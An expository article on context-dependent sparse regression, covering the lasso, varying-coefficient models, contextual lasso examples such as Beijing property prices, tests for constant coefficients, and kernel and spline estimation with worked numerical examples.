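# Context-dependent sparse regression: interpretable models whose selected features change with context

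## Linear models whose features change with context

Context-dependent sparse regression is a family of statistical methods that predict an outcome from a weighted sum of a few features. The features used and their weights depend on the context of each case, such as a location, an hour of the day or a patient's age. *The Contextual Lasso* (Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn, 2023) fitted such a model to property sales in Beijing, and the model gave the presence of an elevator no weight in the inner city, where older buildings mostly lack one. Statisticians began letting regression weights vary with another variable in the early 1990s. The lasso, which drops features from a regression by setting their weights to exactly zero, got its name in 1996. Methods that let the selected features change from case to case came about two decades later.

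The starting point is ordinary linear regression, which predicts an outcome y from features x₁, …, xₚ as

ŷ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Here β₀ is the intercept, and each coefficient βⱼ is the change in the prediction when xⱼ increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Least squares, the standard fitting method, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors over the data. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a paper on drawing biological hypotheses from nucleotide sequences, gives a typical short model, with ten features that describe the sequence on either side of an exon (a segment of a gene that is kept in the finished RNA). The features are on a common scale, so the coefficients share a unit and a reader can compare them to see which features matter, in which direction and how strongly.

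A linear model gets harder to read as it uses more features, because each coefficient can be interpreted only with the other features held fixed. A reader has to keep two other features in mind for a three-feature model and thirty-nine for a forty-feature model. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist George Miller's figure of seven items, give or take two, as the most a person can handle at once. That figure is a rule of thumb from work on memory and judgement rather than on regression tables, but it is hard to dispute that more features make a model harder to read.

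### How the lasso produces exact zeros

Before 1996 analysts had two standard ways to tame a long regression. Subset selection keeps some features and discards the others. The result is readable, but each feature is either in or out, so a small change in the data can produce a very different list. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them all smoothly towards zero and leaves every one of them in the model. Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, wanted the readability of the one and the stability of the other. His method solves

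minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

The analyst chooses the budget t, usually by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. The budget has no effect if it is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the least-squares coefficients. Setting t to half that sum has roughly the same effect as keeping the best half of the features.

The case of two features shows why the lasso sets some coefficients to zero. The allowed pairs (β₁, β₂) fill a square whose corners lie on the axes. The contours of the squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution, and the lasso solution is the point where the smallest ellipse that reaches the square touches it. This point is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. Ridge regression's allowed region is a circle, which has no corners, so its coefficients are rarely exactly zero.

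An equivalent form swaps the budget for a price: minimise half the squared error plus λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|. For every budget t some price λ gives the same answer, as Ryan Tibshirani, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, points out, although the exchange rate depends on the data. The price form makes the zeros easy to derive. Take a single coefficient whose least-squares value is b. The lasso chooses β to minimise

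½(b − β)² + λ|β|

Suppose b is positive and start at β = 0. Moving up by a tiny amount δ lowers the first term by about bδ and raises the second by λδ. If b is smaller than λ the move costs more than it saves, so β stays at exactly zero. If b is larger, it pays to keep moving until the saving per step, which has shrunk to b − β, equals λ. That happens at β = b − λ. Negative values mirror this, and the whole rule, soft-thresholding, is

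β = b − λ if b > λ; β = 0 if −λ ≤ b ≤ λ; β = b + λ if b < −λ

Ridge regression charges λβ² instead. That price is almost flat near zero, so the first step away from zero is nearly free and always worth taking. With λ = 0.3, and with best subset selection paying 0.3 for each coefficient it keeps, the three methods treat the same least-squares values like this:

| Least-squares value | Best subset | Ridge | Lasso |
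|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 |

The lasso soft-thresholds each coefficient separately only when the features are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, the shrinkage depends on the correlations, and a single lasso coefficient can even be larger than its least-squares estimate on the same features. The sum of the coefficients' absolute values is still always smaller.

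The first row of the table shows the price of the method. A coefficient of 2.0 is nowhere near the threshold, and it loses 0.3 all the same. Statisticians call this shrinkage bias. It turned up in Tibshirani's own 1996 example, which predicted prostate specific antigen, a blood marker, in men about to have prostate surgery. Out of eight measurements the lasso kept three: cancer volume, prostate weight and invasion of the seminal vesicles. Subset selection kept the same three and gave them larger coefficients. (Tibshirani also refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. The middle 90% of the resulting coefficients excluded zero for cancer volume and for seminal vesicle invasion, but not for prostate weight, so even here one of the three choices was shaky.)

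Thompson and colleagues describe the bias towards zero as generally useful when observations are few or noise is high, because it steadies the estimates, and as a handicap when data are plentiful and clean. One remedy, the relaxed lasso, uses the lasso to choose the features, refits those features by least squares, and then takes a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. In simulations by Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, the relaxed lasso matched the best method in every scenario, while best subset selection often did worse than the plain lasso unless the signal was strong. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) still used the relaxed lasso as its main bias-corrected benchmark. Another remedy, used by Fontaine, D'Silva and colleagues (2026) in *Locally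 sparse varying coefficient mixed model*, penalizes coefficients less when their unpenalized estimates are large.

### Letting context choose the features

All of these methods produce one list of features and one set of coefficients for every case. To relax that, split the inputs into two groups. Explanatory features, written x, are the variables that may appear in the linear model a person reads. Contextual features, written z, decide which explanatory features the model uses and with what coefficients. Thompson and colleagues define the contextually sparse linear model as

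E[y | x, z] = Σ xⱼ βⱼ(z), summing over the features j in S(z)

The left side is the expected outcome for a case with features x in context z. On the right, the coefficient function β(z) gives the coefficients for each context, and the active set S(z) lists the explanatory features whose coefficients are not zero there. The formula omits the intercept for brevity, which can also change with z. For a yes-or-no outcome, the same sum gives the log-odds.

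Several familiar models are special cases:

| Model | Active set S(z) | Coefficients β(z) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | every feature, always | constant |
| Lasso | one subset, the same in every context | constant |
| Varying-coefficient model | every feature, always | change with z |
| Varying-coefficient model with global selection | one subset, the same in every context | change with z |
| Contextually sparse linear model | changes with z | change with z |

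The varying-coefficient model is the oldest of the context-dependent models covered here. Fan and Zhang (2008), in *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, trace it to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu in 1991 and to an extension by Hastie and Tibshirani in 1993. They motivate it with two examples. Economists who study growth across countries often assume that a factor has the same effect everywhere, yet its effect plausibly depends on how developed the country is. Studies of infant mortality in China that hold effects constant over time don't account for the changes the country has gone through since 1949. Letting the coefficients vary addresses both problems, but it doesn't make the model shorter, and a reader with forty features now has to follow forty changing coefficients.

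### Two contexts, worked through

Let z be 0 or 1, equally often. Let there be four explanatory features, each with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), independent of one another and of z. The outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + noise when z = 0
y = x₃ + x₄ + noise when z = 1

and the noise has variance 0.25, which is the lowest mean squared error any model can reach.

Consider first the best linear model that ignores z. With independent standard features, the least-squares coefficient of xⱼ is simply the average of xⱼ times y. For x₁ that average is 1 when z = 0 and 0 when z = 1, so 0.5 overall, and the same goes for the other three. When z = 0 this model's error is

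0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₄ + noise

The four feature terms and the noise each contribute a variance of 0.25, for a total of 1.25. By symmetry, the total is the same in the other context. The fixed model therefore uses four features and has a mean squared error of 1.25, while a contextual model with S(0) = {1, 2}, S(1) = {3, 4} and every active coefficient equal to 1 uses two features in each context and has an error of 0.25.

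The coefficient 0.5 is wrong for every feature in both contexts. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Inference*, call this failure a phantom population, meaning that when several groups are equally common, one global model can settle on an average case that matches none of them. The lasso does not help, because all four least-squares coefficients are 0.5 and soft-thresholding shrinks them equally until they all reach zero at λ = 0.5. (In a finite sample, chance would break the tie arbitrarily.) Adding z to the fixed model as a fifth feature does not help either, because the average outcome is zero in both contexts and z would get a coefficient of zero. Instead, z changes the slopes: β₁(z) and β₂(z) equal 1 − z, while β₃(z) and β₄(z) equal z. If y = x₁ in one context and y = −x₁ in the other, the fixed coefficient is zero, and the lasso discards the only feature that matters.

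The next table gives the relative loss for the original example, which is the test loss divided by that of a model with only an intercept. The intercept-only model has a loss of 2.25, the variance of y. The varying-coefficient row assumes unlimited data and no penalty. Its estimates for the irrelevant features get close to zero but don't reach it, so the reader still has to read four numbers.

| Model | Features per prediction | Features across contexts | Mean squared error | Relative loss |
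|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, any two features | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Fixed, all four features | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Varying-coefficient | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Contextually sparse | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The example favors the contextual model because the two contexts share no features and the analyst already knows that z separates them. If y = x₁ + x₂ held in both contexts, a contextual model would have no advantage, and one that fitted each context separately would usually predict slightly worse because each set of coefficients would be estimated from half the data.

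### Two kinds of selection and two ways of counting

Global selection drops a feature in every context at once, while local selection can drop it in some contexts and keep it in others. In the example, global selection would remove nothing because each of the four features matters in some context, but it would remove a fifth feature that mattered in none. The distinction matters in work such as that of Fontaine and colleagues, who treat time as the context and compare the microbes in the mouths of mice as cancer develops. Global selection identifies the microbes whose abundance differs between groups at any time, and local selection also identifies the weeks in which it differs. Fontaine and colleagues report that most early selection methods for varying-coefficient models were only global, and that local methods first appeared in 2015.

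Each kind of selection has its own count. Features per prediction is the average size of the active set over the test cases, and features across contexts is the number of features the model uses in at least one context. For the contextual model above, they are 2 and 4. Which count matters depends on the reader. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, argue that a person affected by a decision does not care about variables that played no part in it, and that a loan applicant refused for lack of a credit history needs to hear about only that factor, however many the model contains. Their measure counts the features one would have to change to reverse the decision, rather than the features in the active set, but the same argument applies to features per prediction.

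Using few features in each context is less helpful to people who have to collect the data or audit the whole system. Data collectors need every feature used in any context, and auditors have to check every version of the model. For example, 24 hourly models with three features each have 72 coefficients in total, which most people would not call a short model.

### A short model from a rule that may be opaque

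The rule that picks the features fits on one line in the two-context example, but it is often more complex. *Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes a system that classifies households as poor or not poor from survey answers and satellite images. A neural network takes the image and outputs the coefficients of a linear model, which then makes the prediction from the survey answers. Urban and rural areas get different coefficients. Al-Shedivat and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation stays simple because the complexity moves into the network that processes the context. Thompson and colleagues also use a neural network to estimate the coefficients β(z).

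The short linear model produces the prediction itself, so a reader who has the coefficients can reproduce the prediction exactly by hand. Many explanation tools instead fit a simple model to a black box after the fact, and that model only approximates what the black box does. However, the reader may still have no explanation of why this context led to these features, or of what would happen in a neighbouring context. For example, when x₁ = x₂ = 1 and x₃ = x₄ = −1, the two-feature model predicts 2 if z = 0 and −2 if z = 1, and a reader could not predict this reversal from the coefficients for z = 0.

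For some uses that is too much to give up. Sun, Chen and colleagues object to local regression, which fits a separate model around each data point, because they say nobody wants each loan applicant to have their own credit-scoring model. A contextual model gives everyone with the same z the same coefficients, so it need not go that far. But the more detailed z is, the fewer people share a model, and with enough detail each applicant again has their own.

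## Deciding what counts as context and whether selection should vary

Someone who builds a contextual model first has to sort the variables into explanatory features x and contextual features z, and no formula does the sorting. Thompson and colleagues note that even the large literature on varying-coefficient models has no definitive rule. Their own advice is to start from what the model is for. A variable belongs in x if someone needs to read its exact effect. It belongs in z if its own effect is of secondary interest, or if the analyst suspects that it changes the form of the model, meaning which other features matter and by how much. If nothing belongs in z, they recommend the ordinary lasso. A workable procedure has four steps:

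1. List the effects that readers need in order to act, and put those variables in x.
2. Put a remaining variable in z if it could plausibly change the coefficients of x.
3. Check that the features in x still vary separately from one another within each context.
4. Fit a few simple baselines and test whether the coefficients really change with z. If they don't, use the lasso.

Location is easy to classify as context. In the Beijing price model, x holds the elevator indicator, the renovation condition, the floor, and the numbers of living rooms and bathrooms, while z is longitude and latitude. A seller can renovate a flat but can't move it, so a coefficient for latitude would be of little use.

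Time is also a fairly easy choice of context. For a house in Mons, Belgium, Thompson and colleagues put 25 temperature, humidity and weather readings in x and built z from the time stamp, using the month, day of the week, hour, and whether it was a weekend. They encoded month, day of the week and hour as sines and cosines so that 11 pm is close to midnight and December is close to January.

It is harder to decide whether age and sex should count as context. With data on 42 Parkinson's patients, the same researchers predicted the progression of the disease from 16 voice measurements and used age and sex as the context, because they considered these different in kind from vocal measurements. The fitted model left out one measure of turbulent noise in speech for 70-year-old women but included it for 75-year-olds, the kind of finding the split is meant to produce. But a doctor might well want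 to know the effect of age itself, and this model has no single number for it. Age changes the intercept and several coefficients at once, so its effect depends on the patient's voice.

The Parkinson's example has a second problem. Age and sex together nearly identify each of the 42 patients, and a random split of the 5,875 recordings puts the same people in the training and test data, so some of the model's accuracy probably comes from recognising patients. It helps to count how many independent people, sites or days share each context before accepting a choice of z.

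### Can the data determine the coefficients?

At a fixed context z, the least-squares coefficients solve

E[x xᵀ | z] β(z) = E[x y | z]

The matrix on the left holds the average product of every pair of explanatory features in that context, with the intercept counted as a feature equal to 1. The equation has a single solution only if no feature is an exact linear combination of the others at that z. *Varying Random Coefficient Models* (2018) gives the condition common in this literature, that the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix stays above a fixed positive number at every z. That eigenvalue measures how much the features vary in the direction in which they vary least. For two standardised features with correlation r it is 1 − |r|, which is 0.02 when r is 0.98.

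Two features can be much more strongly correlated within one context than overall, which can make the lasso's choice between them in that context unreliable. Suppose two room sensors vary separately by day but rise and fall by the same amount at night. The night data then determine only the sum of their coefficients. If that sum is 1, the lasso penalty is the same whether the coefficients are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 each, so the choice of sensor for the night-time model is close to arbitrary.

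The elevator feature in Beijing shows how this can mislead a reader. If no building in a district has an elevator, sales there contain no information about what an elevator is worth. The squared error is the same for any coefficient and the penalty is lowest at zero, so the fitted model drops the feature. A reader could easily take the zero to mean that elevators add no value there, when it only reflects a lack of evidence. Inner Beijing has some elevators, though few, so the actual estimate may rest on some data. Readers can't tell which interpretation is right from a map of zeros, but they can from a count of how often each feature varies in each region.

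An extreme version arises when a feature in x can be computed from z. Let x₁ = h(z), for instance the distance to the city centre when z is longitude and latitude. Then

β₀(z) + β₁(z) h(z) = [β₀(z) + β₁(z) h(z)] + 0 · h(z)

and the bracket is simply another context-dependent intercept. At a site 5 km from the centre, an intercept of 60 with a distance coefficient of −2 predicts 50, and so does an intercept of 50 with a coefficient of 0. No amount of data can separate them. With a penalty on β₁ but not on the intercept, the fit will put the whole effect of distance into the intercept. An analyst who wants a price per kilometre therefore has to use a coarser context, such as the district. The same goes for a variable placed in both x and z.

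A feature that z almost determines causes a milder form of this problem, because the precision of a coefficient depends on how much the feature varies within a context. If the hour accounts for 99% of the variation in a temperature reading, an hour-dependent model can use only the remaining 1%. With the same noise, it needs about a hundred times as many observations to estimate the coefficient as precisely as it would if the reading didn't depend on the hour.

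Assumptions can fill the gap. *Control Variables, Discrete Instruments, and Identification of Structural Functions* (2018) proves that when the analyst specifies the form of the interactions in advance, enough variation over a set of contexts with positive probability can identify the whole model. For example, if an elevator's value is assumed to change linearly with distance from the centre, data from the outer districts can determine the line and so give a value for the inner city, but that value is reliable only if the assumption holds.

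### Why x should not choose its own coefficients

It is tempting to skip the split and let every feature influence every coefficient. The prediction is then Σ xⱼ βⱼ(x), and Thompson and colleagues call such models difficult to interpret. The derivative shows why:

∂ŷ/∂xⱼ = βⱼ(x) + Σₖ xₖ ∂βₖ(x)/∂xⱼ

If the coefficients depend on x, changing xⱼ changes them too, so βⱼ is not the full effect of xⱼ on the prediction. If they depend only on z, raising xⱼ by one unit at a fixed z changes the prediction by exactly βⱼ(z).

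Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks Using Local Fidelity Regularization*, give a simple example of a correct prediction made with the wrong weights. They study networks that read all the features and output a weight for each. If the true relationship is y = x₁ + 3x₂, then y is 14 at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4. A network that outputs weights of 7 and 0 also predicts 14, although the true weights are 1 and 3.

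Hammer and colleagues add that a lasso penalty makes this worse. The example supports this, although not with those weights, which sum to 7 while the true weights sum to 4. Weights of 0 and 3.5 also predict 14, and they have a smaller sum than the true weights. The solution with the smallest penalty puts all the weight on whichever feature is largest in that case, regardless of its importance.

They also ran a simulation with y = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ plus a little noise. The best possible mean squared error was 0.0100, and the network reached 0.0115. At the test case they examined, the true local effects were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's weights were −0.005 and 0.009, so a reader would have concluded that neither feature mattered. This is one case from one run, and a different network architecture gave weights closer to the true effects (0.49 and 0.70). Adding a penalty for local models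 that predict nearby points poorly brought the weights to 0.66 and 0.91 with almost no loss of accuracy.

A split between x and z guards against this only if z is coarse enough for many cases to share nearly the same coefficients.

### Baselines to fit first

Each of a handful of simpler models isolates one thing that context might be contributing.

Adding the context z to a lasso as ordinary features lets z shift the prediction without changing any slope. If a contextual model can't predict more accurately than this baseline, accuracy is no reason to use it. Thompson and colleagues left the context features unpenalized in this lasso, which is sensible because the penalty could otherwise drop them and weaken the baseline.

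**Separate models for each category** show whether slopes differ without assuming how, and can reveal a coefficient whose sign flips between groups. Yao and colleagues say this option needs the most data, because each model is fitted only to its own group's cases and a group absent from the training data gets no model. One news dataset, with seven channels and 51 features, would need 357 slopes. If separate models predict better than a shared model in the large categories but worse in the small ones, the slopes probably differ and the small categories need to borrow data from the others.

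A dense contextual linear model keeps every feature and lets every coefficient vary with z. Comparing it with the lasso shows how much varying the coefficients helps, and comparing it with a sparse contextual model shows how much selection helps or hurts. It can do very badly on small samples, as it did in some of Thompson and colleagues' simulations.

Comparing the model with a black box trained on all the variables indicates how much accuracy the linear form loses. If the black box is clearly more accurate, the features in x probably have curved effects or interact with one another within a context.

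The relative losses that Thompson and colleagues reported in 2023 show how differently these comparisons can turn out:

| Data | Lasso with context as features | Dense contextual linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing property prices | 0.892 | 0.505 | 0.515 |
| Energy use in one home | 0.690 | 0.387 | 0.433 |
| Popularity of news articles | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.903 |

Context is clearly worth having for the first two. For the news articles, using the channel as context barely improves accuracy. The argument for a contextual model there has to rest on shorter feature lists, since the sparse version used 12.6 features per prediction and the lasso used 22.4.

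The cause of the large gap for Beijing is still unclear. The lasso could use longitude and latitude only as linear effects, and city prices are unlikely to rise steadily from west to east. Part of the gap may therefore come from a flexible intercept rather than from changing slopes. A model with fixed slopes and a flexible intercept β₀(z) would separate the two, and I would include it as a baseline for any spatial data.

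The table also shows a neural network scoring below a linear model twice, so it is a poor estimate of the best achievable performance. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, are a safer choice for tabular data. Hammer and colleagues compared models on seven classification datasets using AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The boosted-tree program CatBoost averaged 0.829, plain logistic regression 0.820, and two neural networks built for tables 0.787 and 0.662. The small gap between CatBoost and logistic regression illustrates that there is little to gain from context on many tables.

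### Testing whether a coefficient is constant

Baselines judge the whole model, while a formal test can examine one coefficient. The null hypothesis is that βⱼ(z) equals some unknown constant at every z. The analyst fits the model twice, once with βⱼ held constant and once with it free to vary, and compares the residual sums of squares (RSS). *Statistical inference for semiparametric varying-coefficient partially linear models with error-prone linear covariates* (2009) uses the statistic

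T = (RSS₀ − RSS₁) / RSS₁

where RSS₀ comes from the constant fit. The freer model nearly always fits better, even when the coefficient is constant, so the analyst needs to know how large T gets by chance. The 2009 paper finds out with a wild bootstrap. This builds artificial outcomes from the constant model's predictions plus randomly rescaled residuals, and recomputes T on each artificial dataset.

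Peng, Xie and Zhao (2018) avoid the resampling in *Fast Inference Procedures for Semivarying Coefficient Models via Local Averaging*. They sort the cases by context, cut them into groups of I neighbours, and treat each coefficient as constant within a group. If the null hypothesis is true and the errors are normal, n(I − p)/I times T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n/I degrees of freedom, where n is the number of cases and p is the number of coefficients.

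They applied the test to daily hospital admissions for circulatory and respiratory problems in Hong Kong in 1994 and 1995, with three air pollutants as x and time as the context. Splitting the two years into ten-day groups gives about 73 groups. By the formula, T then averages about 0.17 even if the coefficient is constant, and it must exceed about 0.21 to be significant at the 5% level.

| Coefficient | p-value for "constant over time" |
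|---|---|
| Intercept | below 0.0001 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.110 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.085 |
| Respirable particles | 0.048 |

The intercept clearly changed, since admissions rose over the two years and varied with the seasons. The evidence about the slopes is weak. The p-value for particles would not be significant after correcting for four tests, and a p-value of 0.085 does not prove that a coefficient is constant. Peng and colleagues also could not reject the hypothesis that the coefficients of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide were zero throughout, and dropped both. They note that an earlier analysis of the same data reached a different conclusion.

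Zhao, Greenwood and Zhang (2026) explain in *Varying-coefficient mixture of experts model for dynamic heterogeneous populations* that letting a constant coefficient vary inflates the variance of its estimate. A varying coefficient is estimated mainly from cases with similar contexts, whereas a constant one can be estimated from every case. When a coefficient appears constant, they average its local estimates into one number. In their own simulation with 500 cases, however, treating three constant coefficients as varying did not noticeably harm the estimates of the others.

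None of these tests says whether the *selection* should vary. A coefficient that runs from 1 to 3 is far from constant and never zero. There are four possibilities:

| The coefficient across contexts | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Drop it globally |
| Constant and not zero | Keep it, with one fixed value |
| Changes but is never zero | Let it vary, without local selection |
| Changes and is zero in some contexts | Local selection |

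To tell the last two apart, the analyst needs the whole curve and its uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues construct simultaneous confidence bands, which are meant to contain the entire coefficient function with a stated probability. A stretch where the band is narrow and contains zero supports local selection, while a wide band around zero shows only that the data are sparse there.

### When the coefficients really are fixed

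A rough calculation shows how much coefficients must vary across contexts before separate models predict better than one shared model. With K equally common contexts, k independent standardised features, n cases and noise variance σ², using the same coefficients everywhere adds an error equal to the variance of each coefficient across contexts, summed over the features. Fitting each context separately removes that error but adds about σ²k(K − 1)/n in estimation error. For 24 hourly models with three features, 2,400 cases and σ² = 1, the added estimation error is about 0.029, so the coefficients have to vary between hours with a standard deviation of about 0.1 before separate models are more accurate. Methods that share data between neighbouring hours lower this threshold but don't remove it.

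In 2023, Thompson and colleagues simulated the limiting case in which contextual features had no influence on the coefficients, including which were zero. Their contextual lasso predicted less accurately than the ordinary lasso and the lassonet, a neural network that selects one set of features for all cases. It still found the right features by learning a constant coefficient function, and the researchers expect it to stay competitive when samples are large.

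### When the context is a whole dataset

Sometimes the relevant context is a property of a group of cases rather than of any single case. For example, a laboratory measurement may be reliable in one hospital and noisy in another, and no column in the data records this difference. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026) summarizes all the unlabelled cases from an "environment", such as a hospital, a day or a region, and uses that summary as the context for choosing which features to use there.

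Their running example has an outcome with two causes, of which only C₂ is observed:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

All the variables on the right are independent with variance 1. X does not cause Y, but it carries information about the missing C₁. In unshifted data, the best predictor is 1.5C₂ + 0.5X, which has a mean squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 for C₂ alone. If extra noise of variance δ² is added to X, the error of this model rises to 1.5 + 0.25δ², so including X is worse than using C₂ alone once δ² exceeds 2.

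Detecting this doesn't require outcomes. For that fitted model, as long as the mean of C₁ doesn't change, X is worth dropping exactly when its variance exceeds that of C₂ by more than 4. Extra noise in C₂ raises both variances equally, so it doesn't affect whether to drop X, while a shift in the mean of C₁ makes X more useful.

The method fits one predictor for each candidate subset of features on the pooled training data. It then records how well every subset predicts in each training environment, and learns a rule that maps summaries such as standard deviations and correlations to a subset. The coefficients within a subset stay fixed. The obvious rival is a contextual model that lets every coefficient vary with the same summaries. Zuo and Wang compared the two in simulations with 20 training environments for each kind of shift and 100 cases in each environment, and obtained these mean squared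 errors:

| Setting | Adapting only the feature set | Adapting every coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 4 irrelevant features added | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 5 irrelevant features added | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| 8 irrelevant features added | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts reach 2.4, test shifts 4 | 2.08 | 2.14 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Full adaptation performs better when there are few features and the training environments cover the test conditions, because the ideal weight on X declines gradually as X gets noisier and a fixed weight can't adjust. It performs worse when many coefficients don't need to change, since it must still estimate how each one depends on the summary, and when test environments lie outside the training range.

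On the real datasets, full adaptation tended to have the lowest error, or the methods performed about equally well. For hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., with four weather variables and each day treated as an environment, the error was 35.08 for ordinary least squares, 33.78 for feature-set adaptation and 30.37 for full adaptation. For income across US states and Puerto Rico, the three errors were practically the same, at 0.6165, 0.6140 and 0.6134.

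The approach needs a batch of cases from the new environment, so it can't handle a single new patient, and some training environments must contain the kind of disruption it is supposed to detect. More data would not solve another problem, which is that extra noise in the unobserved C₁ and extra noise in X can produce exactly the same distribution of C₂ and X. X becomes more useful in the first situation but should be dropped in the second. Zuo and Wang point out that no rule based on unlabelled data can be right in both, whether it adapts the feature set or every coefficient, so the choice requires knowing which kind of change is plausible.

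## Varying-coefficient models and interaction penalties

After dividing the variables into explanatory features x and context variables z, the analyst has to estimate a function βⱼ(z) for each feature. Hastie and Tibshirani's 1993 varying-coefficient model lets these functions take any shape, so data alone can't determine them. If no two cases share a context, a model with p features has p unknown coefficients for each case and only one outcome from which to estimate them. Every method in this family therefore assumes something about how the coefficients in different contexts are related. The most common assumption is that they change smoothly, so cases in one context help estimate the coefficients in similar ones.

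### A weighted regression at each context

Kernel estimation uses smoothness directly. To estimate the coefficients at a context z, it fits a linear regression in which cases from nearby contexts count more:

minimise over b: Σᵢ K(|zᵢ − z| / h) (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)²

zᵢ is the context of case i, h is the bandwidth, and the kernel K gives a weight that is highest at distance zero and falls with distance. One common kernel gives a weight proportional to 1 − d² to a case d bandwidths away, and no weight to cases more than one bandwidth away. The solution b estimates β(z). Mapping the coefficients at 1,000 locations takes 1,000 regressions, each with its own weights.

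A wider bandwidth includes more cases but mixes contexts whose coefficients differ. If the true coefficient is z² and the weights are even, the average coefficient in a window from z − h to z + h is z² + h²/3. This overstates the coefficient at z by 0.12 when h = 0.6 and by 0.03 when h = 0.3. Halving the bandwidth therefore removes three quarters of the bias but also half the cases.

Estimates are worse at the edge of the data because all the neighbours lie on one side. If a coefficient rises by 1 per unit of z, a plain average at the left edge is too high by h/2. The usual remedy is to add the products xⱼ(zᵢ − z) to the regression, so that it estimates both the level and the slope of each coefficient at z. *Local Adaptive Grouped Regularization and its Oracle Properties for Varying Coefficient Regression* (Brooks, Zhu and Lu, 2014) applies this to maps, where z has two coordinates. With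 two coordinates, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times for a fixed coefficient.

Things get much worse with more contextual features. Take 10,000 cases spread evenly over a unit cube and a window of width 0.2 in each direction:

| Contextual features | Cases in the window | Width needed to keep 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
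| 1 | 2,000 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.58 |
| 5 | about 3 | 0.72 |

Three cases can't determine an intercept and three slopes. Widening the window to 0.72 restores the sample size, but the window then covers almost three quarters of the range of every contextual feature, so the estimate is hardly local. Real contextual features are often correlated, which leaves more cases in the window than in this table. Even so, kernels work much better with one or two contextual features, such as time or map position, than with a patient record that has twenty.

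### Splines and penalties on whole functions

A spline method builds each coefficient function from a fixed set of simple curves φₗ, called basis functions:

βⱼ(z) = Σₗ aⱼₗ φₗ(z), which gives ŷ = Σⱼ Σₗ aⱼₗ · xⱼφₗ(z)

The second formula is an ordinary linear regression on the products xⱼφₗ(z). With 40 features and 10 basis functions, it has 400 coefficients, which are estimated together in one fit to all the cases. Having several contextual features is still a problem. With five, a grid with 10 basis functions per contextual feature needs 100,000 basis functions for each βⱼ.

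An ordinary lasso on the 400 numbers would be a poor way to drop features. If it sets nine of a feature's ten numbers to zero, the remaining one still gives a nonzero curve and the feature stays in the model. A group penalty charges λ Σⱼ ‖aⱼ‖ instead, where ‖aⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of feature j's numbers. When the products are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the result is soft-thresholding applied to the length of the vector. If b holds the least-squares values,

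aⱼ = (1 − λ/‖b‖) b if ‖b‖ > λ, and aⱼ = 0 otherwise

For b = (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, a λ of 0.3 gives (0.12, 0.16), and a λ of 0.5 or more removes the feature. The ordinary lasso with λ = 0.3 would give (0, 0.1), which sets one coefficient to zero but keeps the feature in the model.

Klopp and Pensky (2013), in *Sparse high-dimensional varying coefficient model*, refine this for a single contextual variable, time. They put the constant part of each function in its own block and split the rest into blocks of about log n numbers, each with its own group penalty. A single fit can therefore drop a feature, give it a fixed coefficient or let its coefficient vary, and the analyst doesn't have to choose among these in advance. The method doesn't identify periods when a varying coefficient is zero. Their theory also assumes that x and z are independent, which fails whenever the features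 depend on the context, as elevators do in Beijing.

Klopp and Pensky wanted to know how well any method could do on this problem. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that a method can guarantee over a whole class of problems. Ghosh, Bhogale and Deshpande (2025), in *Fitting sparse high-dimensional varying-coefficient models with Bayesian regression tree ensembles*, prove a bound of the same kind for several contextual features. Up to a constant, the squared error of the estimated coefficient functions can't be guaranteed to fall below

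d log(p/d) / n + Σⱼ n^(−2r/(2r + sⱼ))

Here d of the p features have nonzero coefficients, sⱼ is the number of contextual features that βⱼ depends on, and r (at most 1) measures smoothness. The first term is the error from selecting the features, and the sum is the error from estimating their coefficient functions. With n = 10,000, d = 5 and r = 1, the first term is 0.003 for a thousand candidate features and 0.006 for a million. The sum is 0.011 if each function depends on one contextual feature and 0.36 if each depends on five. These values omit constants, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. The error grows much faster with the number of features in z that each coefficient depends on than with the number of candidate features in x.

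### Finding regions where the effect is zero

Local selection requires a coefficient to be exactly zero throughout a region. *Locally sparse function-on-function regression* (Bernardi, Canale and Stefanucci, 2021) does not treat a coefficient as locally sparse where it only changes sign or touches zero, because neither lets a reader ignore the feature over a range of contexts.

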